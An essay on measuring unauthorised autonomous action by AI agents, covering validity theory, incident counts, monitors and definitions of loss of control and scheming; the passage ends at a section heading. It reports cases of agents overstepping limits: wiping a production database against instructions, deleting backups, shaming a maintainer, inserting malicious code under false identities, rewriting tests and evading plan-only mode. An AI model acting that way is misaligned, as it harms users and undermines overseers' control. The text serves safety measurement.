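# Construct Validity of Indicators of Unauthorised Autonomous Action by AI Systems

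## Constructs, indicators and validity

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. The concept comes from psychological and educational testing. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to measurements of AI systems. Some of those measurements concern unauthorised autonomous action, in which an AI system exceeds the authority its principals gave it, on its own initiative. A principal is a person or organisation entitled to instruct the system, such as its developer, operator or user. In an ordinary case, a user asks an assistant to sort a folder, and the assistant also deletes the user's backups to save space.

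Suppose that an organisation publishes a monthly count of such cases, and that the count goes from 40 to 80. What has doubled? The list has twice as many entries, and that much is certain. But the length of the list depends on how much people used AI systems that month, how often the systems overstepped per session of use, and what share of the cases somebody noticed and reported. If the list contains no false reports, the count is the product of these quantities:

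count = sessions × overstepping rate × share reported

The invented figures below show four ways to get from 40 to 80.

| | Sessions | Oversteps per 1,000 sessions | Share reported | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 4% | 40 |
| Second month: more use | 2,000,000 | 1.00 | 4% | 80 |
| Second month: more reporting | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 8% | 80 |
| Second month: more overstepping | 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 4% | 80 |
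| Second month: more use, more reporting, less overstepping | 1,600,000 | 0.78 | 6.4% | 80 |

In the last row, the count doubles in a month when systems overstepped about a fifth less often per session. Nobody who has only the count can tell these rows apart. The count can also reach 80 with no change in the other columns if the people who keep the list widen their definition of a case.

### What the terms mean

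A construct is an attribute that people must infer from evidence because they cannot observe it directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a tape. An AI system's propensity to overstep, meaning how likely it is to do so when it has the opportunity, is a construct. The prevalence of overstepping, meaning how often it occurs across all use in a period, could be counted in principle, but it is a construct for practical purposes because nobody sees all the use. Propensity and prevalence can change independently. If companies give their AI agents access to more bank accounts, for example, prevalence may rise while each system's propensity stays the same. The number of sessions in the table measures exposure, the amount of use in which the behaviour could have occurred.

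An indicator, or proxy, is an observable quantity that people use as evidence about a construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of an indicator for a stated use.

Both qualifications in that definition matter. Someone estimating how many staff the organisation needs to process reports can take the rise from 40 to 80 at face value, because the workload has doubled. Someone who takes the same rise to mean that AI systems have become twice as likely to overstep needs further evidence. Since one reading of the number 80 is sound and the other is not, it makes little sense to call the number itself valid or invalid. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes the same point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

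The further an interpretation goes beyond the observation, the more evidence it needs. The claim that next month's list will have more than 60 entries concerns a criterion, which anyone can check directly when the month is over. No single later observation will settle the claim that AI systems are becoming less obedient, because it concerns a construct. A figure too weak to support this broad claim may still support the narrow one, so a weak indicator is often a reason to narrow the claim rather than discard the data.

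### Four kinds of indicator

Public incident counts are tallies of cases reported in news stories, user complaints and developers' own disclosures. They concern real-world events, but they usually come without a denominator, such as the total number of sessions, so forty cases in a million sessions look the same as forty in a billion.

Researchers obtain violation rates from test runs. They put a system in a controlled environment, give it a task and a limit to respect, and report the share of runs in which it exceeded the limit. The total number of runs is known exactly, but the researchers chose the conditions, which are artificial.

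A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that examines the activity of a deployed system and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Alerts therefore come from real use, and the monitor's operator may know the total activity examined, which is needed to calculate an alert rate. Some alerts may be false, so estimating the number of unauthorised actions from the number of alerts requires the monitor's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

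A survey share is the percentage of respondents who give a particular answer, such as the percentage of companies whose managers say that an AI agent did something without permission in the past year. The unit is the respondent, so a company with one case counts the same as a company with a thousand, and a share of 30 percent gives almost no information about how often agents overstep. The share also depends on which cases managers know about and how they interpret "without permission".

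### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests that they had nothing to check against. It came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what evidence a test should have before publication, and Cronbach and Meehl set it out. An employer can check a test meant to predict job performance by comparing scores with later performance, and a teacher can make a spelling test by sampling the words that pupils should know. But a trait such as anxiety proneness has no accepted measure to compare scores with and no agreed list of contents to sample from.

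Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws may be merely statistical, and the network may be sketchy, but at least some of the laws must involve observable things. A construct then implies that those who have the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. Cronbach and Meehl were writing about people, but this is also a fair description of a propensity in an AI system. Researchers validate an interpretation by deriving predictions from the network and testing whether they hold.

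Their worked example is a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. The claim that X measures anxiety proneness needs more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic aspiration. X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with vocational aim or social class, which fits anxiety and counts against aspiration.

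The same reasoning would apply to a violation rate. If the rate reflects a propensity to overstep, it should fall when the task gives the system nothing to gain by overstepping, and it should hardly change when researchers reword the instructions without altering their meaning. When such a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow for three explanations, and the failure alone does not show which is correct: the test does not measure the construct, the theory about the construct is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction.

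They were also sceptical of reducing validity to one coefficient, although they thought that data could sometimes set bounds on the share of a test's variance due to the construct. If a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of that knowledge, then at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, this suggests a lower bound of 36 percent. The share due to creativity then lies between 36 and 84 percent.

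They require people who validate a measure together to accept roughly the same network, a condition that is especially awkward for measures of AI behaviour. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades one that a test works may persuade the other that it does not. Two readers of an incident list have the same problem if one counts only breaches of explicit prohibitions and the other counts anything the user would not have wanted.

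Messick's *Validity* (1987) treats the various types of validity, such as content and predictive validity, as sources of evidence for a single concept, construct validity. He organises this concept by two distinctions, between the evidence for a test and its consequences, and between interpreting a score and using it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he repeats his 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. This judgement is a matter of degree and stays open, because fresh evidence is needed to show whether a score means the same thing in a new group or setting. Messick's main threats to validity are construct underrepresentation, where a measure leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons outside the construct.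 He holds that both occur in every assessment.

Messick also uses the word "score" for any summary of regularities in behaviour, including school dropout rates. This matters here because an incident count or a survey share is much more like a dropout rate than like an intelligence test. Theorists still disagree about whether consequences are part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, treats supporting what a score means and supporting how people use it as separate tasks.

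A single overall judgement gives an investigator little idea where to start. Michael Kane's argument-based approach has two steps. The investigator first writes out the interpretation/use argument, which is the chain of inferences from an observation to a claim and then to a decision, and then evaluates each inference. Kane distinguishes four kinds of inference: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

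Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this whole tradition was mistaken. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. This makes validity a fact about the world rather than, as Messick held, a judgement about evidence. They therefore argued that research should focus on the process by which the attribute affects the score, and less on how the score correlates with other things.

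The difference between the two accounts affects how easily a misleading indicator is identified. If the number of newspaper articles about AI rose and fell almost exactly with the true number of oversteps, because both grow with the use of AI, the two would be strongly correlated even though oversteps do not cause the articles. On the causal account, the article count would therefore not measure overstepping. If use levelled off while systems became more reckless, oversteps would increase but the article count would not. Cronbach and Meehl could reach the same conclusion, but only after somebody had thought to look for evidence that separates overstepping from use. The causal account leads to it immediately because it first requires a mechanism by which oversteps affect the indicator.

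The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. An AI system may readily delete files without permission but never spend money without it. If those behaviours do not correlate, a "general tendency to overstep" may be only an average over several separate dispositions, with no single attribute causing the scores. Cronbach and Meehl are more lenient, and accept constructs that do little more than summarise a cluster of observed behaviours.

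The philosophy paper *Valid for What?* examines several versions of the idea that a causal link can make validity independent of circumstances, and casts doubt on it. A monitor's performance in different settings suggests why. The monitor may respond reliably to oversteps when an agent writes software, because it can read every command, but may miss them when the agent negotiates with a supplier by telephone. The causal link exists only in the first setting, so one still has to name the setting before calling the monitor valid.

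In practical work on AI indicators, these accounts are easier to combine than the differences between them suggest. Kane's chain identifies the links to check, and the causal question is a demanding test of each one. Links that fail the test usually do so because of one or both of Messick's two threats.

### One violation rate, link by link

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has decided to release a new AI agent if a grading program finds violations in fewer than 5 percent of its test runs. The program finds a violation in 30 of 1,000 runs, or 3 percent, so the developer releases the agent.

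In scoring, a grader labels each run "violation" or "no violation". Grading mistakes make these labels less reliable, and they matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. A grader that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 will flag about 30 runs in total. The published rate is then three times the true one, although the grader was right in 98 percent of all runs. Vague rules also make the labels less reliable. If the agent tries to open a forbidden file and the test environment blocks it, one grader may record a violation and another may not. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a model of how weaknesses compound from one stage to the next in automated evaluations of AI agents that have several such stages.

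Generalisation is the inference from these 1,000 runs to all the runs that the same kind of test could have produced. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so the rate is probably between 2 and 4 percent. Often they are not independent. The 1,000 runs might consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, with all 30 violations coming from one scenario. The developer then has a sample of only 20 for drawing conclusions about other scenarios, and the one-point margin is too narrow. A fresh set of 20 might contain no scenario of that sort, giving a rate of zero, or three of them, giving a rate of 9 percent.

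Extrapolation means using an agent's behaviour in a test to infer how it will behave in deployment. The researchers designed every run to give the agent a chance to overstep. In real use, perhaps one session in 500 offers such a chance, so a propensity of 3 percent would mean about 6 oversteps per 100,000 sessions. This calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in both settings. That assumption fails if customers give the agent tools that the test did not include, or if the agent acts more carefully when it sees signs of a test. More runs of the same test will not solve this problem, because they only make the estimate for the test conditions more precise.

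The last step is the decision. Even if the agent does overstep in 3 percent of its opportunities after release, the developer needs a reason to set the limit at 5 percent. A company might tolerate 3 percent in an agent that arranges meetings but refuse it in one that pays invoices. The rate also gives equal weight to reading one file too many and to wiping a database, so it is the wrong quantity for a developer who cares mostly about rare disasters, however accurate the first three steps were.

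Very modest claims require only the start of the chain of inferences. "The grader flagged 30 of these 1,000 runs" requires no inference, and "the agent committed violations in 3 percent of these runs" requires only the scoring inference.

We can conclude that one developer's agent is safer than another's because its rate is 3 percent rather than 6 only if we trust the chain for both agents. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines this problem for attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke an AI system into misbehaviour that succeed. It argues that using the same measurement procedure on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. The same procedure could also mislead for unauthorised action. If one agent declines half of the test tasks at the outset, it has no chance to overstep in those runs, so its lower rate may reflect unwillingness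 to work as much as respect for limits.

### How validity theory reached AI evaluation

For a long time, machine learning researchers had little need for these ideas. They trained a system on some of their examples, tested it on the rest, and claimed only that it could do that particular task, which was close to what they had observed. Claims became broader with general-purpose language models. A high score on mathematics olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve algebra textbook exercises. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, yet claims of this second kind became common.

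Early work that borrowed from psychology examined particular metrics. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), for example, used Messick's unified theory to build a framework for examining the metrics researchers use to judge machine-written text. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divided measurement in general into four levels. For overstepping, the background concept would be the loose idea that AI systems sometimes exceed their authority. The systematised concept would be an explicit definition, the instrument would be a set of test scenarios with a grader, and the measurements would be the verdicts on individual runs. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, nobody can later say whether a blocked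 attempt to open a file should have counted as overstepping.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, provides the fullest evidence on actual practice. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). They ended with 445 benchmarks, which 29 expert reviewers coded for signs of construct validity.

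Most of the papers (78.2 percent) define the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, and Bean and colleagues single out benchmarks for alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend) as often having contested targets, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the papers present any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. The percentages are lower for later steps in Kane's chain. Only 16.0 percent of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which bears on generalisation, and fewer than 10 percent use complete real-world tasks, which bears on extrapolation.

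These percentages also depend on a chain of inferences. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is moderate, so differences of a few points between categories mean little, but it is unlikely to overturn a finding as lopsided as 16 percent. The corpus stops at 2024 and covers papers about the capabilities of language models, with alignment benchmarks making up 8.1 percent, or about 36 of the 445. The review is good evidence about published research benchmarks, but applying it to the tests that developers ran on autonomous agents in 2026 is an extrapolation, and it provides no evidence about incident lists or surveys.

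More recent work tries to quantify validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* starts from the idea that scores on benchmarks for the same ability should correlate, and that the pattern of correlations should also separate different abilities. The simplest mathematical model for this, the latent factor model, treats each score as partly the result of a hidden quantity the benchmarks share and partly of things specific to that benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same two criteria to 56 AI benchmarks. For unauthorised action, the method would need several indicators meant to reflect one construct, and their makers would first have to agree on which actions count as unauthorised.

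## What counts as unauthorised autonomous action

An AI system's action counts as unauthorised and autonomous only if the system took it on its own initiative and exceeded its authority in doing so. The assistant's deletion of a user's backups clearly meets both conditions, but many reported cases are harder to classify.

Whether an agent acts on its own initiative is independent of whether it exceeds its authority. An agent acts on its own initiative but within its authority when it picks a search term or decides which file to read first. If it breaks its operator's rules because a criminal told it to, it exceeds its authority without acting on its own initiative.

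### Acting on its own initiative

The most precise published wording of the initiative condition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. They define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

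The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent that moves machinery or sends money without authority causes a control incident even if nobody's security fails.

The reference to adversaries excludes a large class of cases. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, as they do the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, calls this exclusion a blind spot for organisations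 that may become victims.

Whether an action caused by prompt injection counts as unauthorised autonomous action depends on what is being measured. A measure of damage should include injected actions, because a company that loses money to a misdirected agent loses the same amount whether or not an attacker caused the action. A measure of how AI systems behave when nobody is attacking them should exclude injected actions, because otherwise it would rise whenever attacks became more common. How easily strangers can trick an agent is also worth measuring and should be measured separately.

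Every agent has been directed to do something, so "directed" needs a careful definition. If a developer tells an agent to make the failing tests pass and the agent rewrites the tests, the developer directed the goal but not the method. A workable rule is that an action counts as directed only if somebody asked for it, deceived the agent into it, or asked for something that plainly required it. The rule also covers mixed cases. If a stranger's hidden message requests one refund and the agent refunds every order that month, the stranger directed one refund and the agent issued the rest without direction.

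The agencies' wording has a gap concerning ordinary users. Suppose a customer sincerely asks an airline's agent for a refund that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent pays it. The payment is "uninstructed" because the operator did not direct it and the customer is not an adversary. If users count as principals, however, a principal did ask for the payment, and the fault is that the agent failed to enforce the airline's rules. This gap matters little in a laboratory test without customers, but more for companies that deploy agents, to which the agencies say the practices may also apply.

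Initiative in this sense does not imply a motive. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a file path has also done something nobody told it to do.

### Three layers of authority

An agent's authority has three layers. Technical permission is what the software lets it do. Explicit instruction is what its principals told it to do or not do. The third layer is the scope a reasonable principal would assume without spelling it out.

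Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, another opinion piece, gives two examples in which the layers differ. A research agent may have permission to inspect a project's code but no authority to contact its maintainer, and a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. In both cases, the agent's account might well let it take the forbidden action.

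Technical permission is therefore weak evidence of authority. NIST, NSA and CISA list "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" among their examples of what a control incident could involve, so access left open by mistake does not authorise an agent to use it. A technical restriction is better evidence of a prohibition, because somebody usually had a reason to impose it, but it can also mislead. If a user asks for a spelling correction in a read-only file, and the agent removes the restriction to make the correction, it has overridden a technical limit that the user may never have known about.

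An action is unauthorised if it was explicitly prohibited, even when the system has the technical permissions to carry it out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to make no changes. The system evidently had the access it needed, but the instructions meant it was not authorised to use it. When principals disagree, the one who set up the system usually takes precedence, so a user cannot authorise what the operator has forbidden. No principal can give an agent authority over a stranger's computer. If a principal orders a break-in anyway, the action is unauthorised but not autonomous, and is usually called misuse.

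The last layer is necessary because instructions never cover everything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows direct orders. Under implicit control, it also applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control alone is unsafe, because a system that takes orders literally can do dangerous things while obeying them.

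An agent has to fill gaps in its instructions, and people can fairly judge it by how it fills them. The standard has to be what a reasonable principal would assume, because if it were what the agent believed its principal would approve, an overconfident agent would be able to authorise its own actions.

If this layer is included, graders will disagree about it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an experimental study of AI agents, avoids the problem by defining a set of authorised actions for each state of the environment. A violation is an action outside that set which visibly changes something and which no safeguard interrupts. A computer can check this if somebody has written the set down. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, likewise starts from a sanctioned set, and counts any action addressed to a resource outside it as an out-of-scope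 attempt. Checking the resource works well for files and servers but badly for the purchasing agent, because it compares offers and places the forbidden order on the same supplier's website.

A list of permitted actions or resources makes a count more repeatable, but the count then misses oversteps that nobody thought to list. Dropping the last layer altogether would mean that deleting the backups was not an overstep, because the user had never mentioned them. A better remedy is to write down more of the limits in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and restrictions, and graders have less to disagree about when operators state limits explicitly.

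### Knowledge, attempts, concealment, persistence and harm

An agent can exceed its authority without hiding what it did, persisting, hurting anybody, or knowing that it was breaking a rule. People often feel that at least one of these features is required, but each only makes a case more serious.

The best argument for requiring knowledge is that knowing violations and blunders predict different future behaviour. An agent that deletes files because it misread a path may stop when somebody fixes the path, whereas one that understood the prohibition and went ahead may do so again wherever a rule stands in its way. But nobody can observe what an agent knew, and its own account is poor evidence. Eurasia Review says that agents' fluent explanations of their conduct cannot replace tool logs and network records. Bouke and *The Missing Boundary* both classify cases without reference to intent.

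The definition should, however, include what the agent could have been expected to know, while what it actually knew affects how serious the case is. Authority depends on what principals communicated, including what they could expect a competent agent to infer. An unstated limit does not restrict the agent's authority if no reasonable principal would take it for granted. TechRadar describes a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If those instructions told the models to attack whatever they could reach, an attack on a real company was the operators' mistake and not an overstep by the models, even though the company had never consented. But if a model came across clear signs that its target was real, continuing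 the attack would be an overstep, because a reasonable principal would want it to stop.

Blocked attempts, such as a failed try at opening a forbidden file, need a decision too. *The Missing Boundary* excludes such attempts, because it requires an observable external effect. NIST, NSA and CISA have a category of "near-miss" for events that fell short of an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Bouke records blocked attempts separately and explains why with a simple equation:

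chance of an out-of-scope effect = chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that the attempt takes effect

Suppose an agent makes an out-of-scope attempt in 4 percent of its steps. If the environment lets 10 percent of such attempts through, each step has a 0.4 percent chance of producing the first out-of-scope effect. If it lets 90 percent through, the chance is 3.6 percent, nine times as high, although the agent is equally inclined to try. Researchers should therefore count attempts to measure propensity and effects to measure damage. Bouke cautions that the chance of an attempt depends partly on what the environment offers and on how earlier attempts went.

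A blocked attempt counts as unauthorised autonomous action because attempting is itself an action, but records should mark it as blocked. This requires keeping evidence of the attempt. The agencies' practices include preserving rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or deployers intend or want. Scheming therefore requires concealment, but exceeding authority does not. An assistant that announces "I deleted your backups to save space" has overstepped just as far as one that deletes them and says nothing. Concealment still affects measurement, because people are more likely to miss actions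 that the agent hid.

Persistence has more than one meaning in this literature. Bouke uses it to mean that an agent keeps acting when it should stop, which he found in 13 of the 22 publicly documented incidents in his audit. Stix and colleagues use it to mean that a harmful process is difficult to interrupt. An action can be unauthorised without either kind of persistence, since an agent can exceed its authority in a single action that takes a second. An order to stop, however, changes the agent's authority, so everything it does afterwards needs a fresh justification. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its power to redirect shipments. The interface confirms the order, but a second software agent keeps issuing changes. Those changes are now unauthorised, even if each would have been acceptable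 an hour earlier, and even if the order never reached the second agent.

The definition of unauthorised action should not require harm, even though that would exclude trivial cases. An agent that reads a colleague's salary file and does nothing with it has still exceeded its authority. NIST, NSA and CISA say that a control incident may or may not affect an outside party, and that severity is a matter of degree. Yet they define incidents to include only "significant" uninstructed actions, without specifying the threshold for significance. They leave incident severity scores to future work and ask organisations to establish their own criteria for now. Two laboratories with identical logs of 200 small oversteps could therefore both follow the guidance, with one reporting 3 incidents and the other 60.

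### Scheming and loss of control

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use "scheming-related" for behaviour that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help people understand it. Misalignment or concealment alone is enough to qualify. The category is therefore broader than unauthorised action in one respect. It includes "situational awareness", such as a system showing that it understands it is in a test, which an agent can do without exceeding its authority.

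The category is narrower in another respect. The researchers had an AI model score reports from 0 to 9 and told it to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which score below the threshold of 5. An agent that destroyed a year's work through a simple mistake would therefore probably not qualify.

In the case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored highest, at 8 out of 9, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The researchers report that the agent's instructions were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour, and that it acted against its owner's intentions. This makes the case a good example of unauthorised autonomous action but a poor example of scheming as they define it, because publishing a blog post is not covert.

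"Loss of control" has an even less settled meaning. Stix and colleagues compared several definitions and applied two of them to the wiped database incident. The incident meets the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The incident does not meet this definition, because people easily regained control.

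A US bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, defines loss of control through seven alternatives, including operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The last alternative ends with the phrase "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies only to the last alternative, almost any overstep counts as loss of control, but if it applies to all seven, hardly any current case does. The difference matters because laws use the term. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report.

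The table applies six definitions to the wiped database. The first two verdicts come from Stix and colleagues, and the others follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Source of the definition | What "loss of control" requires | Does the wiped database qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody has control, and there is no clear path to regaining it | No |
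| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven alternatives, such as exceeding the intended scope | Yes, unless the harm phrase applies to all seven |
| *The Missing Boundary* | An unauthorised action has an external effect that no safeguard stops | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system | Arguably |
| Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* | Oversight fails, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Probably not |

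Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

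The degrees are based on 12 scenarios, from a review of 130 works, that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate of the damage. Those estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the scenarios is a deviation. Yet the wiped database and the matplotlib affair are both deviations, and the scheme does not distinguish between them. The graph also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot separate a disaster that people could stop quickly from an equally costly one that they could not. The degrees are useful to a government planning for emergencies, but they do not help anyone decide whether an agent exceeded its authority, because a system can cause enormous damage while doing exactly what its principals asked.

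### Hard cases

The table shows how five harder cases that come up in practice would probably be classified under four of the definitions. The "external effect" column uses the definition in *The Missing Boundary*.

| Case | Unauthorised autonomous action | Control incident | External effect | Scheming-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an agent to clear a cache, and it wipes the drive | Yes | Yes, if significant | Yes | No, if it was a mundane error |
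| A stranger tricks an agent into paying out funds | No, an attacker directed it | No | Yes | Unclear |
| An agent in plan-only mode starts a second agent with write access | Yes | Yes, if significant | Depends on whether starting an agent counts as an effect | Yes |
| An agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose nobody permitted | Yes, if a reasonable principal would object | Yes, if it breaks an implicit policy and is significant | Depends on how the operator listed authorised actions | Yes, if the evidence is clear |
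| A task invites the agent to find another route, and it goes around a restriction | Depends on what the invitation covered | Depends on the same thing | Depends on the written list | No, if the prompt explains the behaviour |

An error and an overstep are hardest to tell apart in the case of the wiped drive, even though it looks like the least controversial case. The request to clear a cache gave the agent authority only over temporary files, so wiping the drive counts as unauthorised action whatever the agent intended. Anyone studying whether agents defy their users would need to separate out such cases, which takes experiments as well as a definition.

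The tricked agent is the only one of the five that falls wholly outside the construct. It still meets the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, which applies regardless of who directed the action. If an organisation switched to that definition, its count of unauthorised actions could rise sharply after a wave of fraud, even if what its agents did without direction had not changed.

Technical permission is a poor test of whether an action is authorised, as plan-only mode shows. In this mode, an agent may propose changes but not make them. The software may stop the agent from writing files without stopping it from starting another agent that can. But the user chose the mode to prevent changes, so delegating the forbidden work counts as unauthorised autonomous action, even if the second agent never writes anything.

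The matplotlib blog post is a real case of an agent using a permitted tool for a purpose nobody had permitted. Whether such cases count as unauthorised depends entirely on what one can reasonably assume the owner would allow, so graders are most likely to disagree about them. Some graders would change their minds if the owner had told the agent to "promote your work wherever you can".

The hardest case is a task that invites the agent to find another route. "If the website is down, get the figures some other way" authorises the agent to look for a second source, but not to guess a colleague's password. Such an invitation can sensibly be read as widening the choice of means without lifting any explicit prohibition or extending to other people's property.

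In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case of this kind, recounted in Eurasia Review. The institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions in the outside world. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agents were technically permitted to use the internet, and the task called for attacking skills, but no reasonable evaluator would have assumed that the task extended to deceiving a volunteer. The 10 runs should therefore be counted, with a note that the task's design made the actions possible.

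Impossible tasks put agents under particular pressure to find another route. Six of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit involved tasks that an agent could not complete within its authority. An agent in that position can stop and report the problem, or it can keep trying until something gives. Bouke models this as a race. If the chances per attempt stay constant, nothing interrupts the agent and it may try indefinitely, then:

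chance of eventually overstepping = chance of overstepping per attempt ÷ (chance of overstepping + chance of stopping per attempt)

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of overstepping and a 1 percent chance of stopping on each attempt, it eventually oversteps in half of all runs. If its chance of stopping rises to 9 percent, it oversteps in a tenth of them, although the chance of overstepping on each attempt is unchanged. Whether a principal has told the agent that it may give up therefore greatly affects the number of oversteps, and a record of the case should include it.

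### One count under several names

The jingle fallacy, a term from psychology, is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. *Scheming in the wild* shows how easily this happens. It counts 698 incidents in transcripts that people posted on the social network X. Most of the text calls them "scheming-related incidents", but the title of a graph calls them "misalignment incidents", and a passage about their growth calls them "scheming incidents", without "related". A summary of the findings presents the method as a way to "monitor loss of control".

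Shaffer Shane and colleagues define their terms carefully, so readers can work out what they counted from the whole paper, but not from the graph alone or a news item based on it. Each of the names already has another meaning. A reader who knows "loss of control" from the International AI Safety Report could conclude that humans irretrievably lost control of AI systems 698 times in five months. In that sense, the correct figure is presumably zero, since the researchers found no catastrophic cases.

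The jangle fallacy is the reverse mistake of treating one thing as several because it has several names. Eurasia Review warns that one company could report a "safety anomaly" while another calls a similar event a "cyber incident" and a third calls it a "research artifact". Someone who searched the companies' reports for one of these terms would find only one of the three events.

The choice of name can matter a great deal. Suppose a list contains 100 actions that exceeded an agent's authority. Attackers directed 20 of them, all of which took effect. Agents took the other 80 on their own initiative, and safeguards blocked 30 of those. In 12 of the 80, the agent pursued a misaligned goal and hid what it was doing. People regained control every time.

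| What the list's makers say they are counting | Total |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised autonomous actions | 80 |
| Loss of control, as an unauthorised action with an external effect | 70 |
| Scheming | 12 |
| Loss of control, with no clear path to regaining it | 0 |

The same list gives two totals for "loss of control", 70 and 0. Readers can work out either total if the list's makers record, for each case, who directed the action, which layer of authority it exceeded, whether it took effect, whether the agent hid it and what harm followed. A number and a name alone don't give readers enough information to do this.

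## Construct underrepresentation: what an indicator leaves out

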